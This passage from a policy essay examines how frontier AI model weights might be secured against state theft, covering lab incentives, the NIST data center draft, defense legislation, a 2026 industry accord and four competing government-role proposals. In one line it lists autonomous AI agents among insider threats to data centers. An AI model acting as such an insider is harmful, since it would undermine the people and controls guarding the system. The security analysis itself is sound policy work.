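Timing is also a problem. Anthropic's main remaining security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. It recommends SL4 for models that can automate the work of large research teams, and it says in the same roadmap that its own models could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027.

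### Why a firm might not pay alone

A lab that pays the whole cost of strong security gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of theft by *p*. A theft would cost the lab *L* and everyone else *D*. The lab gains from the measure only if *C* is less than *pL*, but society as a whole gains if *C* is less than *p(L + D)*.

A one-year delay at a 1-gigawatt site plus the 20 percent rise in construction costs would come to about $8 billion. If the measure made theft 20 percentage points less likely, and a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and the rest of the world $100 billion, the expected saving would be $2 billion for the lab and $22 billion for everyone together. The lab would refuse to spend $8 billion to save $2 billion. The loss figures are invented, but there is a gap between the lab's saving and the total saving whenever most of the harm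 falls on outsiders, as it would if a hostile state used a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons research.

Competition makes a lab less willing to pay for this security alone. If securing its models slows it down, it may lose customers, investors and staff to rivals, but if every lab slowed down equally, none would fall behind. Securing one lab also makes the world less safe than securing all of them would, because a state that finds one lab's model too hard to steal can steal a similar one from another lab.

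Setting an example may not be enough. Karnofsky thinks that some companies just behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. Anthropic promises to delay its own work until it is at least as careful as its competitors if each of those with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks. But Anthropic would need strong evidence of what those competitors were doing, and labs have good reason to hide the details of their security.

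A law requiring every frontier lab to have the same protection would keep a careful lab from falling behind domestic rivals, though the lab might still fall behind foreign ones. A subsidy would help by lowering *C* until the lab's own expected loss justified the spending. A legislature could enact either measure without secret knowledge or help from an intelligence agency.

Anthropic blurs this distinction when it quotes RAND's sentence about assistance from the national security community to illustrate why the highest security levels may need collective action. An agreement among all the labs to adopt SL5 would not give any of them access to government records on job candidates, and free staff vetting by an intelligence agency would not make up for slower research.

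### Reasons to pay anyway

Labs have strong commercial reasons to protect their models. A frontier model is among the most valuable things a lab owns, and its theft could help a competitor catch up. These reasons surely justify a good deal of security, and Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that labs can afford protection against most attackers. It is less clear that they justify SL5, because a state that uses a stolen model in secret may never take a customer from the lab, and the lab will probably replace the model before long.

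A lab has a stronger commercial reason to defend against sabotage than against theft. Thiergart warns that a lab sabotaged just as AI research becomes automated might never catch up. The lab itself would bear that loss, and many of the same defenses protect against both theft and sabotage. As models take over more of the research, *L* grows, and even a purely selfish lab has more reason to pay for these defenses.

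Labs can also keep costs down by preparing their sites for SL5 early, as the SL5 Task Force recommends. In the earlier example, preparation cost $2.8 billion, while a six-month shutdown to rebuild cost $12 billion in lost revenue. At those figures, a lab should prepare if it sees more than about a 23 percent chance of needing SL5 at that site. The threshold would be higher if the lab could keep part of the site running while it rebuilt, and lower if the calculation included the cost of rebuilding.

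Preparation deals with construction and delay, but not with the slower research and restricted public service that begin only when a lab switches SL5 on. Those are the effects that put it behind its rivals, so a lab might pay to prepare on its own and still hesitate to switch SL5 on unless its competitors had to do the same.

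## What governments have begun and what analysts propose

Only a government can make every competitor adopt the same protection, and the United States has not done so. It has mostly written standards and guidance, starting with the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", the plan recommends two actions:

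- Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead this work, together with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers. NIST's part includes its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.
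- "Advance agency adoption of classified compute environments" for AI. The plan names no lead agency for this.

The centers must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly what SL5 means. But they are meant for military and intelligence work, in which AI models will handle some of the government's most sensitive data. The plan does not itself secure the commercial data centers where labs train and store their models. Labs would benefit only indirectly, for example if they adopted the same standards or if military orders led suppliers to develop better equipment.

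Another part of the plan recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading American developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. This is close to the assistance RAND had in mind, but the recommendation is a single sentence with no budget, deadline or list of services.

### NIST's draft and the July workshop

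A year later, NIST published a first draft on the security of AI data centers, SP 800-239, and took comments until September 25, 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and looks for threats that the guidelines miss. It discusses theft of weights, tampering with the built-in software of chips and servers, and insiders, including AI agents that act on their own. Its recommendations are basic, and Guo and Tomlinson expect NIST to write fuller guidelines later.

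The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage. NIST has left staff, the supply chain and the building to a related project. The draft therefore omits vetting, trusted suppliers and accreditation of buildings, which are three of the four areas where the SL5 design relies on a private substitute.

Companies do not have to follow the draft. It also does not automatically apply to the military and intelligence centers in the Action Plan, because NIST's guidelines cover national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve. However, the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors already have to follow an older NIST catalog of security controls, and that the new document could become a requirement for them too.

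Just before the draft came out, NIST held a two-day workshop on the subject. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), a RAND researcher presented an SL3 standard, Tomlinson presented CAISI's framework for an AI data center security standard, and Thiergart presented the SL5 Task Force's design. None of the talks had SL4 in its title. A finished SL3 standard would help labs close ordinary security gaps but would not be enough against states.

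### What Congress has required

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defense law Congress passed in December 2025, orders the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary. The NSA may work with companies that volunteer. It may publish the guidance in classified or unclassified form, and labs have no duty to follow it.

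The proposed *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) has a very similar purpose. It would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" and report to Congress on its progress. FedScoop reports that the bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers. By early 2026, Congress had passed neither the House bill nor the Senate version, S. 3202, but Section 6601 had already made much of their content law. In March 2026, the NSA published guidance on risks in the AI supply chain, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The guidance overlaps with the task in Section 6601 but is narrower than a plan for protecting weights.

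*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the same defense law, is closer to a legal requirement. It requires the Defense Department to write security rules for companies that develop, store or run AI systems for it. The rules cover model weights, source code and training methods. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, and the department must weigh the benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI development.

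These rules apply only to systems that the Pentagon acquires. A lab can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon, and they probably would not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research. The Cipher Brief argues that theft of such unreleased models is the real risk to American interests.

One existing channel for warnings has meanwhile weakened. A 2015 law set up voluntary sharing of cyber threat information between companies and the federal government. It expired on January 30, 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The defense law also has a section on data centers at military bases, but it concerns their energy and usage needs. None of these measures pays for a high-security building that a commercial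 lab could use.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

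Protecting model weights from theft is not among the main commitments in these accounts. The audits could still cover it, since an auditor who examines a company's internal controls might also examine how it guards its models. If so, the accord could provide a way to check security claims that outsiders now have to take on trust.

### Four proposals

Analysts want the government to do more, though they differ widely on how much. Researchers behind RAND's 2024 report have proposed a national sprint to SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. The NSA would teach labs its methods for auditing software, and the government would release anti-tampering technology for hardware and facilities that it has sometimes refused to share. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important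 AI systems every three months with attacks that commercial testers cannot replicate. Federal agencies would also design screening for AI staff and share threat intelligence.

The most expensive part is a set of data centers. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small prototypes to run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be critical to national security. Full-scale SL5 centers would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, that budget might pay for only one or two of the largest sites, so labs might have to share.

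IFP wants to give labs the option of moving into an SL5 building, and its essay leaves open whether the government would require them to use it, pay them to, or let them choose. This makes the plan politically easier, but a lab might still hesitate to move in while its rivals stayed out.

IAPS asks for less. Drawing on 21 experts, it makes four recommendations:

- NIST and other agencies should write a security standard for AI data centers, beginning with today's best practices and adding protection against states in later phases.
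- Governments should fund neglected research, such as protecting AI chips from attackers who measure their electrical signals. In the United States, this could start with two new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.
- Labs and governments should tell each other about attacks, including unsuccessful ones. OpenAI did not notify the authorities about its 2023 breach because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better placed to judge that.
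- Governments should find out which data center components come from China and move production to more trusted countries.

Under this plan, the public would pay for research and companies would pay for their own buildings. Most of the pressure on companies would come through procurement and export rules, though companies might also have to report incidents. The standard would help a careful lab prove its security to investors, insurers and customers, so the lab could recover some of the cost.

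*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes the smallest role for the state. It compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. Many standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, but most data in a training cluster moves between chips inside the building, often too fast for ordinary inspection tools. Labs also save copies of a model throughout training to recover from crashes. Each copy is a complete model that someone could steal, and existing standards do not protect these copies well enough.

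The study recommends adapting NIST's strictest set of general controls to AI, as the SL5 Task Force did for its draft. Companies would carry out and pay for the measures. The adapted controls would give labs a common vocabulary and a better basis for audits, but no intelligence, vetting or money.

At the other extreme, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. It is modeled on the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and a private contractor leads the work. Governments, companies and investors would together spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing clusters in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and could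 later absorb the remaining private efforts, with chip makers selling their best chips mainly or only to it.

Belfield ranks a purely national project first for security, the allied project second and a purely private project last. Belfield also ranks the allied project last for feasibility, but still prefers it, mainly because it would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries. These rankings are one author's judgment. The F-35 program is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

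The four proposals compare as follows across the five kinds of government involvement:

| | IFP | IAPS | Foundation for American Innovation | Belfield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice and standards | Guidelines on screening and access | A new standard, written in phases | Existing standards adapted to AI | Strict security rules for the partnership |
| State-only services | Test attacks, threat intelligence, faster clearances | Declassified threat intelligence | None | Security agencies protect the sites |
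| Money | Tens of billions for buildings, plus research | Research grants and prizes | None | Governments share a bill of hundreds of billions |
| Legal requirements | Possible later | Incident reports; rules on suppliers | None | Possible limits on chip sales to outsiders |
| Hosting or control | Government owns the SL5 centers | None | None | US government makes the main decisions |
| Left to companies | Whether to use the centers, unless a law requires it | Building and running their own sites | Nearly everything | Technical work and a share of the profits |

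Labs cannot supply some protections for themselves, including vetting and classified warnings. Only IFP and Belfield deal seriously with vetting. IFP would give selected industry staff access to classified warnings, while IAPS relies on declassified ones, which may arrive later and with less detail. Neither IFP's list of actions nor IAPS's four recommendations includes deterrence, the top priority of the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted.

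### Objections to a larger government role

Critics of government involvement can point to the government's own security failures. IAPS, which wants more government involvement, acknowledges that foreign states often breach even high-security government systems. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union despite some of the strictest secrecy in history.

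The usual answer to the objection that governments leak secrets is that labs are worse at protecting them. Belfield considers companies less secure than states, and a lab at SL3 would probably gain from intelligence agencies' experience even though those agencies sometimes fail. The record of government leaks is also a better argument against government hosting than against warnings or vetting. An agency can warn a lab about a spy without having a copy of the weights, but a government data center that holds several labs' models would be a more attractive target than any one lab. Reports from IFP's test attacks would also describe each lab's weaknesses in one place.

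Clearances raise a different problem, because frontier labs depend on foreign researchers. Belfield notes that staff at many government sites must be citizens and must not have close relatives in hostile countries. They may have to disclose their finances, drug use and sexual history, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. Belfield expects rules like these to hurt recruitment and slow research. American employers also cannot legally discriminate against noncitizens unless the government requires it, so a lab could not copy the rules on its own.

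IFP proposes screening designed for AI staff, with exceptions to employment law if necessary, and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent. Such screening could look at a person's ties instead of excluding everyone with a foreign passport. A lab could limit it to the people who can reach the weights, since the SL5 design lets other researchers work from outside the enclave. Limiting the screening would be harder if it also had to protect training methods, which many more people need to know.

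The atomic spies are a poor argument for a citizenship rule. Fuchs was a German-born British citizen, and several others, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, were Americans.

A lab that works closely with intelligence agencies may also have to keep more secrets from the public. Belfield argues that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics because too few people could check the claims behind them. In the "missile gap" panic, for example, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Strong protection for whistleblowers, a culture of internal debate, and oversight by Congress and the courts would reduce this danger.

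In August 2026, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration would show its rules for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI, objected that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

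The rules a lab must meet can be public even if its defenses are secret. NIST, for example, published its data center draft and invited anyone to comment. A civilian agency could set public requirements while the NSA privately warned labs about particular threats. Outsiders would still have trouble judging whether the private warnings worked, so Belfield's oversight measures would still matter.

A lab that depends on the state's help may find it harder to refuse the state's demands. The government could threaten to withdraw the building it owns, the staff's clearances or the warnings it supplies. Nolan also reports a worry that Washington may be quietly choosing which companies get a head start, since smaller labs outside the process cannot see the rules.

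The U.S. government has shown it is willing to use its power over labs. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. A June 2026 executive order called for voluntary government access to top models before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which describes the withdrawal, concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

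The episode concerned the release of models, not their protection from theft. It is evidence that the government can stop a product, but not that it makes such demands in return for security help. The Commerce Department did not need a security partnership to act, so a lab that turned down threat warnings or help with vetting would still be subject to the same power.

Relying more on the government for security could still leave companies less able to resist its orders. A company can challenge an export order in court while its weights stay on its own machines, but it would be in a weaker position if the government controlled the building that housed them. Congress could reduce this risk by having the government offer vetting and warnings to every frontier lab on the same terms, and by separating those services from the officials who decide on model releases. CAISI, which is helping to write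 the security standards, is currently part of the same department that made Anthropic withdraw its models.
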